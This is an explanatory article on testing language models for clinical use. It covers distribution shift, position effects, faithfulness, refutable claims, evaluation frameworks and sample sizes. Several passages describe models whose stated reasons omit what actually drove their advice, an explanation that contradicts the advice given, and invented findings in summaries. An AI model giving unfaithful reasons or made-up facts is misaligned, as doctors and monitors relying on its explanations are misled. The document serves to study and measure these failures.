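# Measuring robustness to distribution shift, position effects and faithfulness in language models for high-stakes use

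## Distribution shift, position effects and faithfulness defined

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing during training. Hospitals, law firms and public agencies use these models to search files, summarise them and draft advice. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations in five months for an assistant built into the record system at one European university hospital.

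People who choose a model for high-stakes use usually start from a test score, the share of cases with known answers that the model gets right. The score describes those cases, and it can fall when the patients or documents change or when the decisive fact appears elsewhere in the file. It also doesn't measure whether the reasons given for an answer are the ones that produced it. Robustness is performance that holds up when the input changes. Faithfulness is a match between what an output states and its source document or the process that led to the answer.

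*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when someone alters the input, or when the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The two can conflict, since a recommendation that stays the same when a patient's oxygen level drops from 97% to 82% is probably wrong. Testers therefore use perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input whose effect on the correct answer they know in advance.

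### Prompts, context windows, chains of thought and judge models

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it answers: the instructions, any documents and the question. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Adding examples can greatly change a model's performance, so a test score applies to the model and prompt together. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) first asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for one-sentence patient summaries without giving it examples, and the model wrongly attached past events to the current visit. They then added three similar cases with summaries by physicians. In a blinded comparison, emergency physicians rated the model's summaries above those of their colleagues, with accuracy scores of 4.18 and 3.40 out of 5 respectively.

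The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Medical records fill it quickly. In the study by Golchini and colleagues, each patient's notes averaged 5,598 words, even though they included at most seven documents from a single earlier admission. Current models can hold far more, but some passages in a record that fits in the window may still have too little influence on the answer. Many systems also use retrieval, in which separate software searches the files and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, so the software also determines their order.

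A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other text, so it may not be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached the answer, even though it often reads like one.

A judge model is a language model that grades or classifies another model's output. A tester might give it a patient's record and a draft summary, and ask whether the record supports each sentence of the summary. This makes it affordable to grade thousands of outputs, but the judge makes mistakes, so people still need to check a sample of its grades.

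### An invented emergency-department assistant

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads an emergency patient's record, recommends admission or discharge, and gives its reasons. If the patient goes home, it also drafts the discharge summary. On the hospital's past cases, its recommendations match those of a panel of senior physicians 95% of the time. This example and all its figures are invented.

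Then the hospital starts receiving patients from a new clinic. The hospital's doctors write full sentences, while the clinic's notes read "SOB, sats 89 RA" (short of breath, oxygen saturation 89% on room air). The assistant overlooks the low oxygen level and recommends discharge. This is a failure under distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model was built or tested on and those it receives in use. Here, the hospital's old cases are familiar data and the clinic's cases are shifted data. Such local habits are common. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that two institutions can use the same coding standard for laboratory tests and still give equivalent tests different codes.

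Another patient has a penicillin allergy. The assistant's discharge plan avoids penicillins when the allergy is on the first page of a long record, but includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, when a tester moves the same line to the middle and changes nothing else. This is a position effect, a change in performance caused only by where the relevant material is in the input. An order effect is a change in the model's choice caused only by the order in which the prompt lists the options, such as choosing "admit" more often when it comes first. Kumar and Mishra use the similar phrase "positional bias" differently, to mean a shortcut that a model learns when the answers in its training data tend to be in the same place.

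The new clinic could cause both problems, since its template may change the wording of the notes and move the allergy line. A drop in accuracy on the clinic's records would not show which change caused it. The tester has to move the line in otherwise identical records to find out.

The third failure is in a discharge summary that reports a normal chest X-ray when the patient's record contains no chest X-ray. This is a failure of source faithfulness, the degree to which the documents given to the model support the statements in its output. Early models often made this error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found invented information in 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4.

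Doctors who review drafts catch some of these errors and miss others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians checked 58 drafts by a language model. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. None of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians counted as seriously consequential. The trial was small and limited to a single centre, but the difference is plausible because a wrong expansion appears where the reader expects a medical term.

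The last failure, a lack of reasoning faithfulness, is harder to see. Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. For example, an assistant recommends discharging a woman with abdominal pain because her vital signs are stable. A tester deletes one line from her record, "17 visits in the past 12 months", and over repeated runs the advice changes to admission. Her vital signs are the same in both versions, so the visit count changed the advice, but the assistant's explanation doesn't mention it.

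The line about 17 visits comes from a real experiment. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that Philip Jarrett's team paired emergency patients who looked about equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which patient should have priority. The team then added details to the records. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that describing a patient as a frequent visitor shifted the choice away from the person who later got worse in up to 9.4% of comparisons. The results varied considerably between models. The reported results cover the models' choices, so they show that such a detail can change a decision, but not whether a model's explanation would mention it.

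### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write *x* for the input (the record) and *y* for the correct answer (admit or discharge). The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the record, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of a record given the answer. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of shift according to which part changes.

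**Changed inputs (covariate shift).** The distribution of records *p*(*x*) changes, but the right answer for any given record stays the same. The new clinic's notes are an example. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes another, in which a hospital updates its screening procedure and a laboratory value that a model relied on then appears less often.

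**Changed frequency of outcomes (prior probability shift, or label shift).** The share of patients who need admission, *p*(*y*), changes, while patients who need it look the same as before. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends this assumption where the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Some invented numbers show why it matters. Say that 80% of patients who need admission are breathless, against 20% of those who do not. In summer 10% of all patients need admission, so the probability that a breathless patient needs it is

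(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

In a bad influenza season 30% of patients need admission, and the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%. The link between breathlessness and serious illness is unchanged, but the best guess for a breathless patient has moved from discharge to admission, so an assistant tuned on summer cases would send too many people home.

**Concept shift** is a change in which answer is correct for a given input. If the hospital opens a home-monitoring service for mild pneumonia, patients with the same records as those it rightly admitted last month should now go home with a monitor, so the old answer key is out of date.

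Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is especially exposed to this. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, note that triage protocols change over time and differ between hospitals, and that staff often learn them on the job from unwritten practice. On records from a US hospital, a language model given a plain prompt matched the recorded urgency level for 56.8% of patients. Adding 40 similar past cases from the same hospital to the prompt raised this to 67.8%, as one would expect if the correct answer depends on local rules. However, the recorded levels were triage nurses' first judgements, including their mistakes, and part of the gain may come from imitating those mistakes.

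Real events seldom fit a single category. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a case of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because people with mild illness stayed away from hospitals while high-risk admissions rose. That must have changed the inputs and the frequency of outcomes as well. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found both changed inputs and changed relations in records of more than 40,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. The main break came when the hospital switched to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, and predictions of death in hospital got worse across that break. Their models used coded tables, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much a language model that reads free text would be affected.

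One well-known failure resembles distribution shift but has a different cause. In 1997 researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive, hoping to identify those who could safely go home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk. As Lasko and colleagues explain, they survived because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model estimated the chance of survival with usual hospital care, but its users needed to know what would happen without that care. More data from the same hospital would not have helped. An assistant that recommends discharge can make the same mistake if its answer key records what happened to patients the hospital treated.

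### Correct, source-faithful and reasoning-faithful outputs

A model can give a correct output without stating the reasons that produced it, and it can give a wrong output even when every statement in that output is supported. The table uses an invented patient with a cough, an oxygen level of 88% and a normal temperature, who has visited 17 times in a year. The correct advice is to admit the patient. We can fill in the column on what produced the advice only because the example is invented. With a real model, testers have to infer this, for example with hint tests, which add a cue to the prompt and check whether the output mentions the cue when the model follows it.

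| Advice and stated reason | What produced the advice | Correct? | Source-faithful? | Reasoning-faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit: oxygen is 88% | The oxygen level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admit: oxygen is 88% | A nurse's remark, "will probably stay" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Admit: earlier pulmonary embolism | "PE" (physical examination) misread as pulmonary embolism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discharge: temperature is normal | The temperature | No | Yes | Yes |
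| Discharge: temperature is normal | The 17 visits | No | Yes | No |
| Discharge: chest X-ray was clear (nobody took one) | The 17 visits | No | No | No |

The second row shows a problem that accuracy alone would miss. The assistant's advice is right and the reason it gives is true and medically sound, but it would still fail the next patient with the same oxygen level and no helpful remark from a nurse. The explanation in the third row is reasoning-faithful, so a doctor can use it to find the misreading.

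Source faithfulness also doesn't guarantee truth. If the record wrongly states that a patient has no allergies, a summary that repeats this is faithful to its source but dangerous. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness either, since a summary can leave out an allergy and still contain only supported statements. Kornblith counted omissions separately and found them in 47% of GPT-4's summaries, slightly more often than inventions.

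Sometimes a model's stated reasoning visibly contradicts its advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. DHInsights, a health-technology outlet, reported one in which the tool's explanation described the danger of early respiratory failure, but the tool advised waiting. The explanation does not account for that advice. A careful reader can notice the contradiction here, but no one could notice one in the fifth row of the table.

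### How an average hides a failing group

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a group makes up a share *w* of all cases, and the model is right on a fraction *a* of that group and a fraction *b* of everyone else, then

overall accuracy = *w* · *a* + (1 − *w*) · *b*.

In a sample of 1,000 of the invented assistant's cases, 50 (5%) come from the new clinic. The assistant gets 30 of those 50 right (60%) and 920 of the other 950 (96.8%), so its overall accuracy is 95%. It would also be 95% if the assistant failed on all 50 clinic patients and made no other mistakes. If the clinic's share grew from 5% to 20% and both accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop to about 89%, even though the assistant had not become worse.

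Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a model optimised for its average error can easily do badly on particular groups, even when the training data represent the real population. Testers can detect this by reporting results for each group separately. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) define group robustness by the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Of the more than 50 biomedical models they examined, 31.4% had no robustness assessment. For the rest, the most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, but the average for each dataset can also conceal poor performance on a particular group.

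In high-stakes use, some errors also do more harm than others. An unneeded admission takes up a bed and a night of someone's time, while a wrongful discharge can kill the patient. Suppose the assistant's 20 errors on clinic patients are all wrongful discharges, its other 30 errors are all unneeded admissions, and the hospital judges one wrongful discharge to be as bad as 50 unneeded admissions. The total harm is then 20 × 50 + 30 = 1,030 units, and 97% of it falls on 5% of the patients. A rival assistant with 93% accuracy, which makes 5 wrongful discharges and 65 unneeded admissions, does 5 × 50 + 65 = 315 units of harm. The weight of 50 is a judgement that people could dispute, but the less accurate assistant does less harm at any weight above about 2.3.

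Real systems err in both directions. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* cites large evaluations in which GPT-4 recommended admission more often than emergency physicians did. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, and its most dangerous failures were among the most and least urgent cases. Overall accuracy counts a missed emergency and an unnecessary admission equally, so a tester has to report the two error rates separately for each patient group that could be harmed.

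## Turning an intended use into claims a test can refute

No test result can refute the statement "the assistant is robust". If the invented assistant does badly on the new clinic's notes, its developer can reply that it was not meant for abbreviated notes. If it puts amoxicillin in an allergic patient's discharge plan, the developer can say that the record was unusually long. To prevent this, testers write down what the assistant is for and which results would count as failure before running any tests. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that checking a system against stated claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings. But whoever writes the claims can leave out what the system does badly, so the claims should come from the intended use rather than the system's known strengths.

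### Describing the intended use

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to settle why they are evaluating and then to define the construct, which is the specific concept or capability they want to measure. The definition should say what it excludes, and evaluators should measure its parts separately. For an application in high-stakes use, the purpose comes down to who uses it, what goes in, what decision comes out, who could be harmed and who checks. For the invented assistant, the hospital writes:

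- **Users:** emergency doctors, including trainees who work nights without a senior colleague.
- **Inputs:** English-language records of adults, from the hospital and the new clinic, up to 300 pages long. Children are out of scope.
- **Decisions:** whether to admit the patient, and which drugs to prescribe at discharge.
- **Harms:** a wrongful discharge, an unneeded admission, a drug the patient can't take, or a false finding that the next doctor relies on.
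- **Human checks:** one doctor reads the recommendation, the reasons and the draft summary, but doesn't reread the whole record.

The last entry determines part of the test suite. The doctor probably won't catch an error if the only sign of it is on page 140 of the record, so the assistant has to find facts wherever they are.

A mistake at this stage can make a careful test useless. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, describes applying the guidance to language models that recommend homes to buyers. It concluded that the highest-stakes choices came at the start, in deciding what to measure and why. It also wants legal and compliance staff to take part, since technical staff may not know which harms the law forbids.

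### Four claims about the invented assistant

A refutable claim names a population, a condition, a measure and a limit. The hospital's four claims, with invented figures, are:

| Property | Population | Condition | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Adults from the new clinic who need admission | The clinic's notes, unedited | Share whom the assistant advises to go home | At most 5%, and at most 2 percentage points above the rate for the hospital's other patients |
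| Position effect | Adults with a penicillin allergy and an infection that doctors usually treat with penicillin | The same record with the allergy line at the start, in the middle or at the end | Share of discharge plans that include a penicillin | At most 1% at any position, and at most 0.5 points between the best and worst positions |
| Source faithfulness | Adults going home | The full record at the time of discharge | Share of draft summaries with an unsupported statement about a diagnosis, drug, allergy or test | At most 2% |
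| Reasoning faithfulness | Adults whose recommendation changes when a tester adds "17 visits in the past 12 months" | The record with that line added | Share of explanations that give the visits as a reason | At least 90% |

The limits should be based on the harms. Suppose the clinic sends 180 adults a year who need admission. A 5% limit would allow wrong advice for up to nine of them, and the hospital has to decide before testing whether that is acceptable. If it waits and the result is 7%, it will be tempted to set the limit at 8%.

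The first two claims limit both the error rate and the gap in error rates between groups, because neither limit is enough alone. An assistant that misses 20% of admissions in every group has no gap but is still inaccurate. One that misses 1% in one group and 4% in another may be safe enough in both, but the gap is a weakness worth investigating.

Measured source faithfulness depends on whether unsupported
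statements or the summaries containing them are counted. If a summary has 20 statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. A developer could truthfully report that 99% of statements are supported while nearly one summary in five contains an unsupported statement. The hospital counts summaries because a doctor signs a whole summary. It would need a separate claim for omissions.

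Of the four claims, the reasoning-faithfulness claim gets the least support when the assistant passes. A failure shows that the explanations omit at least one influence, but a pass applies only to the line about visits. If adding the line changes only three recommendations, a pass is almost no evidence of faithfulness, so the tester also has to report how many changed.

All four claims are about rates over many runs, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) that succeeds on a task 70% of the time and may fail on any given attempt. If a single answer changes after the allergy line moves, the change could be due to chance. A test needs enough cases and runs to tell a real difference from noise. NIST, the US standards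 agency, has published statistical methods for this in its report AI 800-3.

### Testing the model and the whole application

The hospital's assistant combines a model with retrieval software and the developer's instructions, and a doctor reads its output. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes output testing from component testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box, while component testing examines its parts, particularly when the outputs are unsatisfactory.

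Some more invented numbers show why the hospital needs both. If retrieval finds the allergy line for 97% of allergic patients, and the model uses the line 99% of the time when it receives it, only 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 96% of these patients get a plan that takes the allergy into account. The model would look nearly perfect if tested alone, but the application fails 4% of the time. Retrieval causes three quarters of those failures, so a better model would barely help.

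The position test is especially easy to get wrong because when a tester moves the allergy line in the record, the retrieval software may still put it in the same place in the prompt, or leave it out. The hospital's claim concerns the record, so the tester should move the line there and run the whole application. To find out whether the model itself is sensitive to position, the tester also has to move the line within the finished prompt.

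Automated scores can miss faults in the software around a model. In its housing evaluation, NFHA had to audit the raw data manually to find invented content and prompt template failures that automated scoring had missed. It also warned that a supplier may withdraw the judge model, which would break the test. A claim should therefore name the versions of the model, instructions, retrieval software and judge, and a change to any of them is a reason to test again.

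The effect of the doctor's review is harder to estimate. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. That is reasonable only if the person catches the errors. In the trial that Yesil described, clinicians caught about 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. If doctors overruled wrong discharge advice at the higher rate, one or two of the nine clinic patients whom the assistant wrongly advises to go home would still go home. At the lower rate, six or seven would. Nobody knows which rate is closer, because overruling advice is a different task from editing a summary.

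To find out, the hospital would have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the assistant. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes such studies as treating the AI's help as an intervention and measuring its effect, much as a drug trial would. These studies are slow and expensive, but the hospital needs one before it claims that the assistant makes *care* safer, because the four claims in the table are only about the assistant.

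### What existing frameworks ask evaluators to measure

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on January 30, 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should record the intended use and the construct, and note whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is a proxy. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST appears not to have issued a final version. The International Network's guidance, which the UK's AI Security Institute announced in July, still linked to the draft, and NIST's news list in early December showed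 no final AI 800-2.

The draft mainly covers capability, although it says many of its practices also apply to robustness. Smith adds that NIST considers benchmarks less effective where a person is part of the process, as is the case in most medical and legal uses. NFHA asked for stricter standards in such fields, including tests for discrimination, separate results for each protected group, human review and monitoring after deployment.

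NIST's other draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), is broader. It introduces a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The framework has no standard list of tests. Marks, a risk consultant, sees that as a strength, since organisations tend to optimise for any fixed score until it stops being informative. But the same freedom lets an organisation choose tests it expects to pass. Publishing the claims and limits in advance would at least make such choices visible. Comments on this draft closed on October 6.

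Singapore's starter kit is more specific and covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to defeat an application's safeguards). The first includes source faithfulness, with tests of whether answers rest on the right documents and whether retrieval works. IMDA tells organisations to set their thresholds before testing and says no single baseline suits every application. Distribution shift, position effects and reasoning faithfulness are not among the five risks. The kit does include perturbation tests, but under bias, where the tester changes selected attributes and checks whether the decision changes.

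*DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) proposes five properties to evaluate in any setting: faithfulness, coherence, robustness, honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge, and efficiency. Users then add properties for their own field. A psychiatrist, for example, might test whether a model discourages self-harm and whether it simply agrees with the patient. In *DICE*, "faithfulness" means following the user's instructions without distorting information, and "robustness" means giving the same output when someone rewords the prompt. An assistant could have both and still fail all four of the hospital's claims. *DICE* also leaves accuracy out of the common list because many uses, such as creative writing, have no single right answer. A hospital would have to add accuracy and find its own methods, since *DICE* doesn't include methods for measuring the properties.

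The Princeton researchers, who have the most data, divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how severe the failures are). Their robustness tests include rephrasing instructions and reordering data fields, and the reordering is close to a position test. Across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only marginally. The models are a generation or more old and the researchers call the findings preliminary, but a hospital can't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent. Their four dimensions don't include either kind of faithfulness.

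### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike these voluntary frameworks, Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, and it applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and for consistent performance throughout their life. They must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers can use backups to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, providers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

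The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't mention position effects or faithfulness. A provider could truthfully declare 95% accuracy for the invented assistant, but the new clinic would learn very little from that figure about how accurate the assistant is for its own patients.

Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2028, and says the delay should allow time for technical standards. Either date could apply to an admission assistant. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but software that guides treatment can also be a medical device, and Secure Privacy,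 a compliance company, places medical devices in the later group.

### When a claim about reasoning faithfulness is needed

A hospital needs a claim about reasoning faithfulness if people or software will treat the assistant's stated reasons as evidence of how it reached its advice. A doctor does this when deciding whether to overrule a recommendation because its reason looks weak. An investigator does it when reading the explanation after a wrongful discharge to find out what went wrong, and a monitoring program does it when searching chains of thought for forbidden considerations. Unfaithful reasons would mislead all three, even if they were medically sound.

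Checking the output is enough when people can verify it without knowing how the assistant produced it. If the assistant lists a patient's allergies and links each one to a line in the record, a nurse can compare the two. A pharmacist can recalculate a dose. Many actions can also be checked this way. In transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and whether a refund is wrong doesn't depend on what the agent wrote beforehand.

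Testers don't always need to test a model's explanations, even to find a forbidden influence. Jarrett's team found such influences by changing the records, which works whether or not a model gives explanations but finds only the influences that testers think of. Faithful explanations could reveal others, which is the best argument for wanting them. But a hint test also uses cues that testers chose, so a pass is useful here only if passing predicts that the model's explanations will also reveal influences nobody tested.

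The wording on the screen can determine which claim the hospital has to defend. If the line "oxygen is 88%" appears under the heading "Relevant findings in the record", the hospital has to show only source faithfulness. If it appears under "Reasons for this recommendation", the hospital also has to show that the finding helped produce the advice. The hospital could change the heading and drop its fourth claim, but it would then have to check that doctors don't still read the list as the assistant's reasons.

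## How many cases and repeated runs a result needs

The limits in the hospital's four claims apply to all the patients the assistant will meet, but a test covers only some of them. If the assistant gives the right advice for 45 of 50 test patients, it scores 90%, but it would probably score slightly differently on another 50 patients from the same hospital. A confidence interval is a range around the score that allows for this variation. If someone repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

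### The margin around one score

The usual calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate. For a score *p* on *n* independent cases, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 82% to 98%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

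Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for language models because the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised tests are often too small for this approximation to hold. They simulated 80,000 small test results with known true accuracy. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving a margin of error of zero for a model that gets 20 out of 20 right.

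Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval. For a score of 45 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%. The choice of interval hardly matters with thousands of cases, but a medical test will seldom have that many if senior physicians must write the answer key, so Wilson is the safer default.

The assistant should pass only if the whole interval is below the hospital's limit, because otherwise it could pass a small test by luck. Suppose it wrongly discharges 6 of 200 clinic patients who need admission. That is 3%, below the limit of 5%, but the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the hospital can't yet say that the true rate is below the limit.

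### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance is 5% when *f* is about 1%, so a model with no failures in 300 cases could still have a failure rate of about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

The hospital's position claim allows a penicillin in at most 1% of discharge plans. To support it at one position, the hospital needs 299 allergic patients with no failures, or 473 with one failure. The 1% limit also applies only to the group the hospital tested. If 60 of the 300 patients come from the new clinic and there are no failures, the failure rate among clinic patients could still be as high as about 5%.

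Rarer failures take far larger tests to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts. A test using a common set of 313 harmful prompts would miss this failure 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts.

### Detecting a fall between two groups of patients

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the number of cases needed in each of two independent groups with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

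*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 to 80% power. For a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, *p̄* is 0.925 and the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435 cases in each group.

The hospital's first claim, which allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points between the rates of wrongful discharge at the clinic and elsewhere, would be hard to test. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% takes about 1,500 patients who need admission in each group. The invented clinic sends 180 such patients a year, so the test would take more than eight years. In such cases, Hickey and colleagues suggest reversing the calculation to find what the available sample could detect. With 180 patients in each group, the smallest detectable rise is from 3% to slightly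 over 10%.

A finding of "no significant difference" from one year of patients would therefore be almost worthless. To claim that there is no important gap, the hospital needs an equivalence test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models. The tester decides beforehand on the largest gap that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one.

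### Running the same case in both conditions

Comparing different patients is inefficient because some are harder to assess than others, and one group may happen to contain more of the hard ones. For a position test the hospital can use the same patients twice. Suppose it runs 300 records with the decisive oxygen reading on the first page, then runs the same records with the reading in the middle. The invented results are:

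| | Middle: right | Middle: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First page: right** | 270 | 12 |
| **First page: wrong** | 2 | 16 |

Accuracy is 94% with the reading on the first page and 90.7% with it in the middle. If these figures came from two separate groups of 300 patients, the difference would be 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time.

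McNemar's test uses only the 14 patients whose result changed. If position made no difference, a change would be equally likely to go either way. With *b* changes from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right,

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (12 − 2) / √14 ≈ 2.7.

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is about 0.9 to 5.7 points, so position has an effect, but its size is uncertain.

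The formula is an approximation, and with so few changes a tester may prefer to calculate the probabilities directly. The exact version treats the 14 changes as fair coin tosses and doubles the probability that 2 or fewer go one way, which gives 0.013. The mid-*p* version subtracts the probability of getting exactly 2 from that result, which gives 0.007. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and advises against the exact one because it is so conservative that it misses real differences. The mid-*p* version's false-alarm rate never exceeded the 5% limit in those scenarios.

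McNemar's test detects only a net change. If moving the reading made 40 patients' results wrong and another 40 right, *z* would be zero, although 80 patients got different advice. Testers should report both counts, the results that became wrong and those that became right. They should also run the unchanged records twice, since some answers change between identical runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a judge model with nothing changed moved the average score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts.

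### Variation between cases and between runs

Suppose two hypothetical assistants both score 80% on 100 patients. Assistant A gets the same 80 patients right on every run, while Assistant B has an 80% chance of being right about any patient on any run. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 4 points. After ten runs per patient, B's standard error drops to about 1.3 points, but A's is still 4 because rerunning A gives no new information. A hospital might also learn to recognise the patients A gets wrong, which it couldn't do with B because B can be wrong about any patient.

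Miller's formula covers both assistants. If *V*ₐ is the variance between cases, *V*ᵣ the average variance between runs of one case, and *K* the number of runs per case, then

variance of the score = (*V*ₐ + *V*ᵣ / *K*) / *n*.

For a fixed number of model calls, adding new patients is therefore always better than repeating runs. Repeats are worthwhile when patients are scarce or their answer keys are expensive, as at the clinic, but further repeats help little once *V*ᵣ / *K* is small compared with *V*ₐ. In one of Miller's examples comparing two models on 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

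The gain from repeated runs can be larger in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining variation was usually between runs. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for faithfulness scores.

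A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the variation, because this changes the system under test. If the assistant will run at a higher temperature in the hospital, the test should use that temperature. Answers can also vary at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a fixed version of a judge model at that setting varied enough between runs to reverse close verdicts.

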